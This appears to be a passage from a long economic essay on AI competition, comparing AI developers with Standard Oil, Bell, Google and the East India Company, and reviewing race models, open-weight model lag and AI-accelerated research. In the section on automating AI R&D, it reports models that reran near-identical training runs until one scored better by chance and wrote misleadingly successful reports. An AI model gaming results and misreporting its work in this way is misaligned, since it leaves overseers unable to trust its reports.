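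The results were worst in the famine of 1769 and 1770. Warren Hastings, who took charge of Bengal soon afterwards, estimated that at least a third of its people had died, though some modern historians think the toll was much lower. He reported to London that tax collections in 1771 were higher than before the famine, because officials had "violently kept up" the revenue. A merchant that depended on Bengal's people as customers would have lost money when they died or became destitute, but the Company could tax the survivors more heavily.

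Power did not make the Company secure. Its employees took fortunes for themselves, its wars were expensive, and its shareholders demanded higher dividends. By 1772 it was short of cash and had to ask the British government for a loan, which gave Parliament a chance to intervene. Parliament then took control in stages:

- In 1773 it lent the Company £1.4 million, limited its dividends, and set up a governor-general and council in Bengal. The directors also had to show ministers their correspondence about governing India.
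- In 1784 it created a Board of Control in London to supervise the Company's civil, military and tax affairs.
- In 1813 it let other British merchants trade with India, but left the Company its monopoly on tea and on trade with China.
- In 1833 it ended that monopoly as well and told the Company to close its commercial business. The Company went on governing India.
- In 1858, after a large rebellion, it transferred the government of India to the Crown.

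After 1833 the East India Company no longer had any customers, yet its shareholders received a dividend of 10.5% a year out of Indian taxes.

Parliament was slow for several reasons. A letter to Bengal took around six months. Members of Parliament owned shares in the Company, and some of its employees came home rich enough to win seats. The government had also arranged in 1767 to take £400,000 a year from the Company, so it had a financial interest in the conquests it was supposed to supervise. Smith called rule by a company of merchants "perhaps, the worst of all governments for any country whatever".

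### How the cases compare with AI

Standard Oil, Bell and Google all needed customers. Each could overcharge people or shut out competitors, but none could make anyone pay for something they did not use. Each also faced a government that could enforce a court order against it, though getting the order could take years. In Bengal after 1765, the East India Company could force people to pay and had no stronger government nearby. It still needed buyers and political support in London, but the people it harmed most had no say there.

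| Company | Main source of income | Main legal action | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | Sales of oil products | Federal lawsuit, 1906 to 1911 | 5 years |
| Bell System | Telephone charges and equipment | Federal lawsuit and break-up, 1974 to 1984 | 10 years |
| Google Search | Advertisers who want to reach its users | Federal lawsuit, 2020 onwards | 6 years so far |
| East India Company in Bengal | Taxes as well as trade | Acts of Parliament, 1773 to 1858 | 85 years |

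Like Standard Oil, AI developers have grown while prices have fallen quickly. It is easy to give them too much credit for this, because much of the fall, as with kerosene, has come from technical progress across the industry. Some developers also control things their rivals need. Google, for example, sells computing capacity to companies whose models compete with its own, which gives it a position a little like Standard's with its pipelines. But no AI developer has close to 90% of the market, several companies sell computing capacity, and the best open-weight models are at most about a year behind.

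Leading AI developers resemble Bell in their research. They employ many of the best people in their field and say that their revenue pays for future discoveries, as Bell's did. They can also keep a discovery to themselves, as Bell did with the answering machine. The main difference is that Bell accepted price regulation and, after 1956, had to share its existing patents and stay within one industry. AI developers have accepted nothing comparable in exchange for their position. The evidence from Bell's break-up is also of limited use here. Watzinger and Schnitzer think a break-up is most likely to help when a company controls something its competitors need and uses it to exclude them. It isn't clear that any AI company is in that position.

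Google is the closest match, partly because it is an AI developer. Chatbot makers also attract people with free products, and they too could pay to be the default assistant on new phones. But a chatbot's answer can cost much more to produce than a search engine's, so a free chatbot is harder to sustain. People are also used to choosing their own chatbot, which could make default positions less valuable than they were in search.

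The East India Company is the weakest analogy for today's AI developers. AI developers have no territory or taxpayers, and governments could easily reach and shut down their offices and most of their data centres. The Company's history is still useful because its position changed so fast. It had traded for a century and a half before Plassey, and many of its directors thought conquest was a costly distraction from business. It became a ruler because its army grew stronger as the state that had restrained it weakened. By the time Parliament acted, the Company had been collecting Bengal's taxes for eight years.

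## How a race can reward being first more than being useful

A company without the East India Company's power to tax can still face a milder version of the same temptation if coming first brings a reward much larger than anything its customers pay. Economists have studied such rewards since the 1970s, first in patent races and more recently in races to build advanced AI.

### Three firms and one prize

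Suppose three companies compete for a prize worth $90 billion, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. The losers don't get their money back. If two of the companies spend $20 billion each, the third does best by spending $20 billion as well. That gives it a one-in-three chance of the prize, worth $30 billion on average, so its expected profit is $10 billion. Its expected profit would be $8 billion if it spent $10 billion, and about $8.6 billion if it spent $30 billion.

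An extra dollar raises a company's chance of winning by its rivals' spending divided by the square of total spending. The company keeps spending until that increase, multiplied by the prize V, equals one dollar. If n identical companies each spend x, the rivals' spending is (n − 1)x and the total is nx, so V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1. Each company therefore spends V(n − 1)/n². With a prize of $90 billion and three companies, each spends $20 billion, and together they spend $60 billion, or two thirds of the prize. With ten companies, each would spend only $8.1 billion, but the total would rise to $81 billion.

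All three companies would be better off spending less. If each spent $5 billion, each would still win a third of the time and expect a profit of $25 billion. But if one then raised its spending to $20 billion, it would win two thirds of the time and its expected profit would rise to $40 billion.

Economists call the part of a firm's gain that comes from its rivals' losses "business stealing." In this contest, every improvement in one company's odds is business stealing, because the others' combined odds fall by the same amount. The formula doesn't include what buyers receive, so the companies would spend the same $60 billion whether the race brought the public enormous benefits or none.

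The prize can also change what a company builds. Suppose a company can spend its next $5 billion on either a better product or more speed. Customers would pay an extra $10 billion for the better product. More speed would raise the company's chance of winning the prize from a third to a half, which would be worth $15 billion. The company will choose speed, even if customers get nothing from it.

This is the simplest form of decoupling, unless the winner has to earn the $90 billion by selling people something they want. The $60 billion might also pay for research that improves the product.

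### Patent races

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), one of the first economic models of a patent race, describes identical firms that each pay for research, with the whole prize going to whichever finishes first. Luck affects the finishing date, but more research makes an early finish more likely. As in the example above, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total research effort, but here extra effort also brings the invention sooner.

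Loury found that each firm spends more than would be best for the firms as a group, because it ignores the damage to its rivals' chances. Too many firms also join the race. When another firm enters, each of the others spends a little less, but the invention still arrives earlier.

Firms enter races too readily because part of what they expect to win would otherwise go to a rival. Suppose a drug is worth $100 million and one team has a 50% chance of finding it. A second team with an independent 50% chance would raise the probability that at least one succeeds to 75%, which adds $25 million in expected value. But the second team expects to receive $37.5 million, because it has a 25% chance of being the only one to succeed and would finish first in half of the cases where both succeed. The extra $12.5 million comes out of the first team's expected winnings. If the second team's research costs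 $30 million, the team will go ahead even though its work adds only $25 million of value.

*Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* points out that some duplication is worthwhile when nobody knows which approach will work, but competing firms may produce too much of it. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) similarly found in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* that competition in research speeds up innovation, possibly beyond the pace that is best for society.

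The word "possibly" matters because Loury's finding about overspending doesn't account for any difference between what an invention earns its owner and what it is worth to everyone. Nordhaus's estimate suggests that this difference can be very large. If patients would gain $1 billion from the drug on top of the $100 million prize, the second team would add about $275 million of value at a cost of $30 million. Firms in a race can therefore spend more than is good for them but less than would be best for the public. To conclude that a race harms the public, we need a further reason, such as a danger that grows as firms move faster.

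### Giving up safety to win

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled an AI race that can end in disaster. Most later models of AI races derive from theirs. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, each firm has a level of capability and gives up some speed for safety. The fastest firm wins, and its precautions determine the risk of a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing.

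Suppose firm A would score 5.0 without any precautions and firm B would score 4.8, and full precautions lower either score by one point. If both firms take full precautions, A wins by 4.0 to 3.8. But B can win with 4.1 if it cuts its precautions so that they lower its score by only 0.7. A then has to cut its own, and the two keep undercutting each other until A's precautions lower its score by slightly less than 0.2. B cannot beat that even with no precautions. The closer the two firms are in capability, the fewer precautions remain at the end.

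This assumes that B would rather win a dangerous race than lose a safe one. Armstrong and his co-authors used "enmity" to mean how much a firm dislikes a rival's victory. A firm with little enmity might accept second place behind a careful rival, since a disaster would ruin it too.

### What a month of delay is worth to a racing lab

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) quantified the choice between speed and safety. His model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its compute to devote to research throughout the period. A lab that devotes a larger share finishes sooner, which leaves safety researchers less time to make powerful models less dangerous.

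Gan measures the danger as cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. Cutting cumulative hazard by 0.08 raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 8% in relative terms, such as from 25% to 27%. The question is how large a cut would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay.

The answer depends on four quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Gan's value |
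|---|---|---|
| N | Number of labs | 3 |
| r | Monthly discount rate, or how much value a payoff loses if it arrives a month later | 0.25% |
| κ | Strength of the contest (each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ) | 0.075 |
| π | The prize as a share of everything the labs could gain together | 0.5 |

With this κ, a lab a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are tied. To see where π comes from, suppose every lab that survives receives one unit of value and the winner receives three more. If all three survive, they gain six units altogether, and the winner's extra three units are half of that.

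If one lab speeds up enough to finish a month earlier, it receives its payoff a month sooner, which is worth 0.25%. Its chance of winning also rises by κ(N − 1)/N², or about 1.7 percentage points. With a prize of three units, the better odds are worth 0.05 units. The lab originally expected two units, one for surviving and one from a one-in-three chance of winning three more, so the better odds raise its expected payoff by 2.5%, or κπ(N − 1)/N in symbols. In total, the lab gains 2.75% by saving a month.

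Against this, the lab has to weigh a higher risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every lab's payoff. A month's delay by all three labs would cut cumulative hazard by some amount, but a lab that waits alone achieves only a third of that cut, because its rivals' research is as dangerous as before. It will wait only if a third of the cut is at least 2.75%, so the full cut has to be three times as large. In general, the cut must be at least

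Nr + κ(N − 1)π = (3 × 0.25%) + (0.075 × 2 × 0.5) = 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month.

Under a common rule, every lab has to use the same research share. If they all wait another month, no lab's odds of winning change, and together they get the full reduction in hazard. The only downside of waiting is then the discount rate r, so they accept another month whenever it cuts hazard by at least 0.25%. If a month's delay would cut hazard by 5%, the labs would agree to wait together, even though none of them would wait alone.

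Gan worked out how long the takeoff period would last in each case:

| Case | Compute spent on research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

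Research almost stops on the 69-month path. The labs still reach the end because Gan assumes their compute doubles every six months whatever they do, which makes it nearly 3,000 times larger by then. Investors might not keep paying for so many chips while the models barely improved. A delay of at most a year is easier to imagine, and the catastrophe probability in that row is still 47%.

### What Gan's result assumes

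In this model, racing labs use 45% of their compute to serve customers, but neither the revenue nor the consumer surplus enters the labs' payoff. A lab therefore can't gain anything by making a more useful product. Gan left out revenue and surplus to isolate the incentive to go faster, but this means that his model assumes decoupling. It can show what would follow from decoupling, but not that decoupling has occurred.

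Gan also based the strength of the contest, κ, on an assumption rather than a measurement. He assumed that racing labs put half of their compute into research and chose the κ that would make them do so. At that research share, another month of delay would cut hazard by 8.3%. Discounting and the shared risk explain why a lab would refuse to wait a month for a cut of up to 0.75%, and he attributed the rest to the contest. Real developers do put about half of their compute into research, but they may do so because a better model will bring in more paying customers. Gan's method would count that motive as part of the contest.

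The 18 months and the 75% risk are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, taken from a worked example. Gan's estimate of the contest's contribution depends on whether he removes it before or after making each lab count all the danger from its own research. On average, the contest explains 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. The contest matters less when the risk of racing is lower, and at a 25% risk its share falls to 44%. Below about 12%, discounting and the shared risk are enough to push labs past the 50% research share without the contest.

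Gan cites surveys of AI researchers in which the median risk estimates are 5% to 10%, though he expects the risk of a full-speed takeoff to be higher. Someone who accepts the survey figures could use his model to argue that heavy research spending is not evidence of a contest.

The model also keeps each lab's research share fixed for the whole period. Real labs watch one another and can adjust their share, for instance by slowing down after a rival does.

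### Racing for something that may be worse than nothing

In Gan's model, the labs all want to finish the race and disagree with the common rule only about speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes a stranger case. Firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of being first to AGI, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. As more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger share of its own to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that does it.

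An invented example shows why a firm might race to build AGI even if it would be better off if nobody built it. Suppose whoever builds AGI gains 10 if it goes well, but there is a 20% chance of a disaster in which every firm would lose 100, including firms that never took part. The winner expects to gain 8 and lose 20, a net loss of 12 compared with nobody building AGI, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But a firm that stays out while a rival builds AGI expects to lose the full 20. If the firm is sure that somebody will build AGI, it would rather lose 12 than 20, so it races.

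Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The school's article suggests this could explain why some AI executives warn about the dangers of advanced AI while spending billions to develop it. But many of them may simply expect AGI to be worth having.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of investment timing. It uses the term "suicide region" for conditions in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. The result applies to races where everyone shares the risk and only the winner gains much.

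Both conditions could fail in practice. If second place is also profitable, as Amodei expects for a market that three or four companies share, a firm gives up less by being careful. In the invented example, suppose a rival's success would bring a firm 9. The firm would then expect to lose 12.8 if the rival won and 12 if it won itself, so even a small cost of racing would keep it out of the race.

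The argument also fails if a firm's restraint would change what its rivals do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes benefit from credibly promising to move more slowly, because its rivals then slow down too. But a firm that wants to race has an obvious motive to believe its rivals would go ahead anyway.

### When self-interest slows a race

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two firms would slow down without an agreement. Each firm can change how fast it raises its capability at any moment, from a complete pause to a maximum speed of 1. Safety improves at a fixed speed g, which is below the firms' maximum. While the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's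 capability rises.

Suppose g is ½, α is 2 and β is 1. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each gains an extra half unit of capability per period. Their profits then grow faster by ½ × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If the hazard from racing is below 0.5, racing is worth the risk for both firms, so neither will stay slow.

If a firm expects its rival to race whatever happens, slowing down means losing the growth from its own progress, which is ½ × 2 = 1. It would still suffer from its rival's progress. It will therefore slow down alone only if the hazard is above 1. If the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Both would be better off keeping pace with safety, but if each expects the other to race, both will race.

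In general, the lower limit is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper limit is (1 − g)α. The difference between them, (1 − g)β, comes entirely from business stealing. If a rival's progress took nothing from a firm's profit, β would be zero, and the two firms would never race while both preferred to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard rise as the firms move further ahead of safety, and compare these limits with a constant hazard that would make racing equally attractive.

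Slowing down can lower a firm's payoff only slightly, even if its rival keeps racing. In one case from Fudenberg and Koh, with a hazard of 0.9, a firm that starts slightly ahead and slows down gets a payoff only about 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start. A modest extra reward for restraint would be enough to make slowing down the better choice.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a model, it can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. A longer delay allows a bigger lead, which makes a promise of restraint more tempting to break.

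Gan leaves customers out of the firms' profits, but Fudenberg and Koh do not. In their model, a more capable firm earns more before any disaster, and all of that money could come from people who find its products useful. Two firms can therefore end up in a race they both regret even when more useful products earn more profit. The problem in that case is that each firm endangers its rival and everyone else, not that it neglects customers.

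Their model also gives a reason for some optimism. If the hazard is high enough, firms slow down purely to protect their own profits. But two firms that both underestimate the hazard could race when better-informed firms would not. The profits they protect may also be much smaller than the losses a disaster would cause to the public.

### People playing a race for money

All these models assume that firms calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, watched real people play a race online. Each participant took the role of a company and played against one other person. In every round both chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. They also earned points each round:

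| Participant's choice | Points if the rival chooses Safe | Points if the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, and the risk rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. A player who always chose Unsafe faced a 10%, 60% or 90% risk, depending on the group.

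The prize makes a tiny lead valuable. If two players choose Safe for nine rounds, they tie and each gets 59 points. If one of them instead chooses Unsafe once, she finishes half a step ahead. Even in the 90% group, her risk of a setback is only 10%, so she expects about 99 points. But if both players in that group always choose Unsafe, each expects fewer than 7 points. In the 10% group, two players who always choose Unsafe expect about 61 points each, slightly more than if both always chose Safe.

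Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in each of the other groups. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitudes to risk would help explain their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

The clearest pattern was that people tended to follow their rivals, though this emerged only in later exploratory analysis. The odds of a person choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times higher, depending on the statistical model, if their rival had chosen it in the previous round. People may have been defending themselves against a faster rival or simply copying what they saw.

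The evidence that falling behind drove unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title implies. In one version of the analysis, each step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but only after a round in which both players chose Safe. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in a version that left out first-round choices. Players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again when they were ahead.

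Theory gives some reason to expect players who are behind to take risks in this game. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg et al., 1983) found that a follower will give up unless it can jump ahead of the leader. The Unsafe option gave participants a way to catch up, so those slightly behind still had a reason to keep racing. AI companies that fall too far behind to catch up might behave differently.

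Every participant had a rival and faced the same prize, so the experiment can't show how much competition contributed to the unsafe behaviour. It also had no customers, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. People playing for £2 may behave differently from executives who could lose a company and who also have to answer to regulators and employees.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same game. Models that chose Unsafe at similar overall rates responded differently to their rivals and to being ahead or behind. Models that recalled the rules well could still have trouble tracking the state of the race or calculating expected payoffs. Simulations like these are cheap to run, but they are not yet a good substitute for evidence about how companies behave.

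## Whether being first in AI brings a lasting lead

The $90 billion prize in the earlier example can change what companies build only if the winner keeps it. Suppose the best model earns its owner an extra $1 billion a month. If rivals catch up in three months, being first is worth $3 billion, and the owner has to build something better to earn more. If they take ten years, being first is worth $120 billion, and the owner can neglect its customers for much longer.

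Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, gave an early and detailed account of how a lead in AI might last. They compared AI with online platforms, where many companies lost money for years until one or a few survived and earned monopoly profits. They worried that AI could go the same way because training is expensive, user data improves models and customers are slow to switch. They also pointed to the companies that control chips and cloud services. Unlike a platform, they added, a developer with better AI can use it to build the next model faster.

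Their own evidence also showed that a lead was hard to keep. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft together took 69% of spending on generative AI. By September 2024, 14 companies had built models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay for the *Minnesota Law Review*'s Headnotes, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject the claim that power over AI will inevitably concentrate in a few firms. They conclude that the AI industry is not a monopoly today, that it probably won't become one, and that anti-monopoly regulation would probably backfire. But their essay covers only the market for models. It sets aside companies that own several stages of production, and it doesn't discuss AI that speeds up AI research.

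### The cost of training a model

Training a model costs the same however many customers it serves, so a company with more customers spends less on training per customer. If training costs enough, the market has room for only one seller. Goldstein and Salib use rough figures of $1 billion to train a leading model, $5 billion to serve its users and more than $10 billion in revenue. If revenue is exactly $10 billion, $5 billion is left after serving users, enough for five companies to train a model each. If training cost $4 billion, there would be enough for only one. In practice the market would have room for fewer companies, because competition would push prices down.

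The number of companies that can survive therefore depends on whether training costs or revenue grow faster, and Korinek and Vipra could not predict in 2024 which would. A figure of $1 billion understates the cost of staying in front because it leaves out most of the experiments that come before the final training run. Anthropic spent more than $4 billion on research computing in the first half of 2026.

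Following the leaders in AI costs much less than leading. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that better methods halve the cost of training a model of a given capability every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $12.5 million in two years. Extra compute also brings diminishing returns. Suppose that ten times as much compute cuts a model's errors by a fifth. If a company spends a tenth as much on compute as the leader, its model will then make only 25% more errors, which many customers would accept for a lower price.

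Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model in 2024 for just over $5 million. V3 easily beat GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million and was the best model in the world in 2023. The $5 million excludes DeepSeek's earlier research, but the GPT-4 figure excludes similar costs. Goldstein and Salib compare this with a railway. If the cost of laying track had halved every eight months, a second company could soon have built a line beside the first and competed on price.

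### How far behind the followers are

A closed developer can charge a large premium only for what open-weight models can't yet do, so how far those models lag is a good measure of how long a lead lasts. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each major open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

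Other measures show longer lags. The results in this table for general capability and cybersecurity appear on *Open-weight models*, a page that collects findings by the research group Epoch AI.

| Measure | Date of finding | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
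| General capability, best model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |
| General capability, best American model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 177 days |

The measured lag also depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results may be closer to what a customer would find with an unfamiliar task. Raschka adds that the leading labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

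The lag has risen and fallen rather than shrinking steadily. In Raschka's data, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. In *Prediction*, Dborin extended a trend line that showed the gap closing on December 3, 2026, but Raschka found a gap of 93 days on that date.

Open-weight models are only a short time behind closed models, but they earn little of the revenue. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites research in which closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. One explanation is that customers are locked in. Another, from Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, is that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". If the second explanation is right, a three-month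 lead can be very profitable, but only for a company that keeps renewing it.

### Data from users

A chatbot with more users collects more conversations, which its developer can use to improve the model and attract still more users. But the value of extra data usually falls as a company gets more of it. Suppose the first million conversations cut a model's errors by ten percentage points and the second million cut them by one. A follower would then gain far more from its first million than the leader would from its second. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that data can even favour the company that is behind if the value of extra data falls quickly enough.

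Goldstein and Salib think user data now matters very little. Developers make much of their progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This requires good problems and realistic virtual environments, which engineers can build without users. Too much training on users' approval can also make a model worse, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

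That argument works best for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and less well for tasks such as planning a sales campaign, where the best evidence of success may come from customers. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data could become important again as developers apply reinforcement learning to more kinds of work. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) says closed labs could pull clearly ahead of open models in one area, possibly by training directly on user feedback. If so, the advantage would go to any company with many active users, whether or not it was first.

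### Whether customers can leave

Even a company with an ordinary model can keep its customers if leaving is expensive. Brookings argues that software developers come to depend on the particular features of one closed model. When OpenAI changed how programs connect to GPT-3.5, the developers of hundreds of applications faced costly changes. Korinek and Vipra point out that flat monthly fees can also discourage people from trying a second chatbot.

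Connecting to a rival's model can be easy, though. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) tried Moonshot's new model on launch day just by entering its name and Moonshot's address in a tool that works with any service using OpenAI's format. A bank would have to do much more, checking the new model's answers and security before relying on it. But it has to repeat many of those checks whenever its current supplier replaces a model, and it could test a rival's model at the same time.

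Anthropic's revenue has grown quickly enough to suggest that lock-in is weak. Goldstein and Salib cite a March 2026 report that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $25 billion and that Anthropic was closing the gap. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that OpenAI's revenue was growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. If Anthropic's annualized revenue was $20 billion in March and both companies kept growing at those rates, Anthropic would have reached about $52 billion by August, compared with $40 billion to $45 billion for OpenAI. This could have happened without many customers leaving OpenAI, because much of Anthropic's growth could have come from new customers or from people who pay for both.

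The lead in capability has also changed hands. Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all had a plausible claim to the best model within two or three years. Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and had far more money and computers than any start-up, but OpenAI and Anthropic still got ahead of it. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. Willison reports that on another index that month, Opus 5.5 scored 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, and Astra and Argon each scored 53.

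There are some signs of a more durable lead. In Raschka's comparison, Anthropic was the first company to reach the score of the best American open-weight model, in June 2026, and the first to reach Kimi's score, in September. It also led in December. Six months is a long time in this industry but short compared with the decades Bell dominated telephones.

### Who controls the chips and data centres

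Companies that supply AI developers may be in a safer position than the developers. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion from its customers and spends $7 billion on computing, which costs the cloud company and chipmaker $3 billion to provide. The developer has $3 billion left for everything else, while its suppliers make a profit of $4 billion. If a rival takes all its customers and rents the same machines at the same price, the suppliers still make $4 billion.

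The AI Now Institute, a research group very critical of large technology companies, argues that cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google benefit whether or not computing stays scarce. If it does, they control the supply. If models become cheaper to run, they can offer more AI for less money through products people already use, such as office software and search. When news of DeepSeek's cheap model cut Nvidia's share price by nearly 17% in January 2025, Amazon's shares rose. Under the terms AI Now describes, Microsoft also received 20% of OpenAI's revenue, so it gained from OpenAI's success while selling its own AI products.

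The markets for cloud computing and AI chips are more concentrated than the market for models. Brookings says that three companies control about two thirds of the world's cloud computing capacity. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, the main type used for AI, in early 2024. Goldstein and Salib agree that the chip market looks much more concentrated than the market for models, and note that Nvidia's profit margins have stayed high. In one of their scenarios, competition leaves each of four AI developers with a profit margin of only 1% on $10 trillion of revenue. They accept that a powerful supplier could then take the gains that would otherwise go to customers.

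Companies that supply the computing power for AI also face risks. A cloud company that builds too many data centres can lose a lot of money if demand is lower than it expected. Nvidia faces competition from Google, which already makes its own AI chips, and from AMD and Intel.

Control over computing could still decide which developer wins. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use its position to "strangle" a company whose models competed with its own. OpenAI has since become free to buy computing elsewhere. A developer that earns more can also outbid its rivals for scarce chips, use them to train a better model, and earn more again. This loop favours the developer with the most money to spend, which may no longer be the one that was ahead in 2023. Because customers provide much of that money, developers also have a reason to keep them happy.

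### AI that speeds up AI research

A developer whose AI could do most of its research would depend less on customers' money and data to stay ahead. It could use its best model to write code and run experiments for the next one, which would do the same work even better. Korinek and Vipra thought this might let a leader keep pulling further ahead, if progress did not become harder too quickly.

AI could not yet do this kind of research alone in the autumn of 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which researchers asked two models to invent a new training method. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a method that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

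GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much its own method slowed training, apparently by copying older ideas. Claude Fable 5 found no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups gave a misleading impression of success. Two newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data but still could not fully match its results, which suggests that they also had difficulty carrying out an idea.

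This was one task, and Owen and Bye stress that progress has been very fast. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. AI can speed up research long before it can do all of it. *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's production code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, each engineer ships eight times as much code as the 2021–2025 average. The company also says that AI can't yet build its own successor and won't inevitably be able to.

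AI developers can write eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress. If a researcher spends half her time coding and half deciding what to try and interpreting the results, and AI made coding instant but changed nothing else, she could finish only twice as many projects. Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses similar reasoning about bottlenecks to work out what Anthropic's figure implies. An eightfold rise in code could mean that AI is also helping with the rest of the work, or that people now write a lot of code that wasn't worth writing before.

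METR examined the question from inside the company. It found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the speedup, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

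Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it could be interpreted in more than one way. The removal is a good reason for caution about the estimate. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers, which suggests it thinks rivals could copy some of what puts it ahead.

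Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, the company's number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI's staff were using its coding agent more, but they also had more computing power, so the rise doesn't show how much the agent contributed. More experiments also don't necessarily produce more discoveries.

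### What a three-month lead could become

A lag in months shows how soon a follower might reach the leader's current level, but not how much better the leader's model is. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another, and AI then makes its research ten times as fast. In the next three months it would make as much progress as it used to make in two and a half years. Its rival might speed up in the same way three months later and so stay only three months behind, but for a while the rival's model would be far worse.

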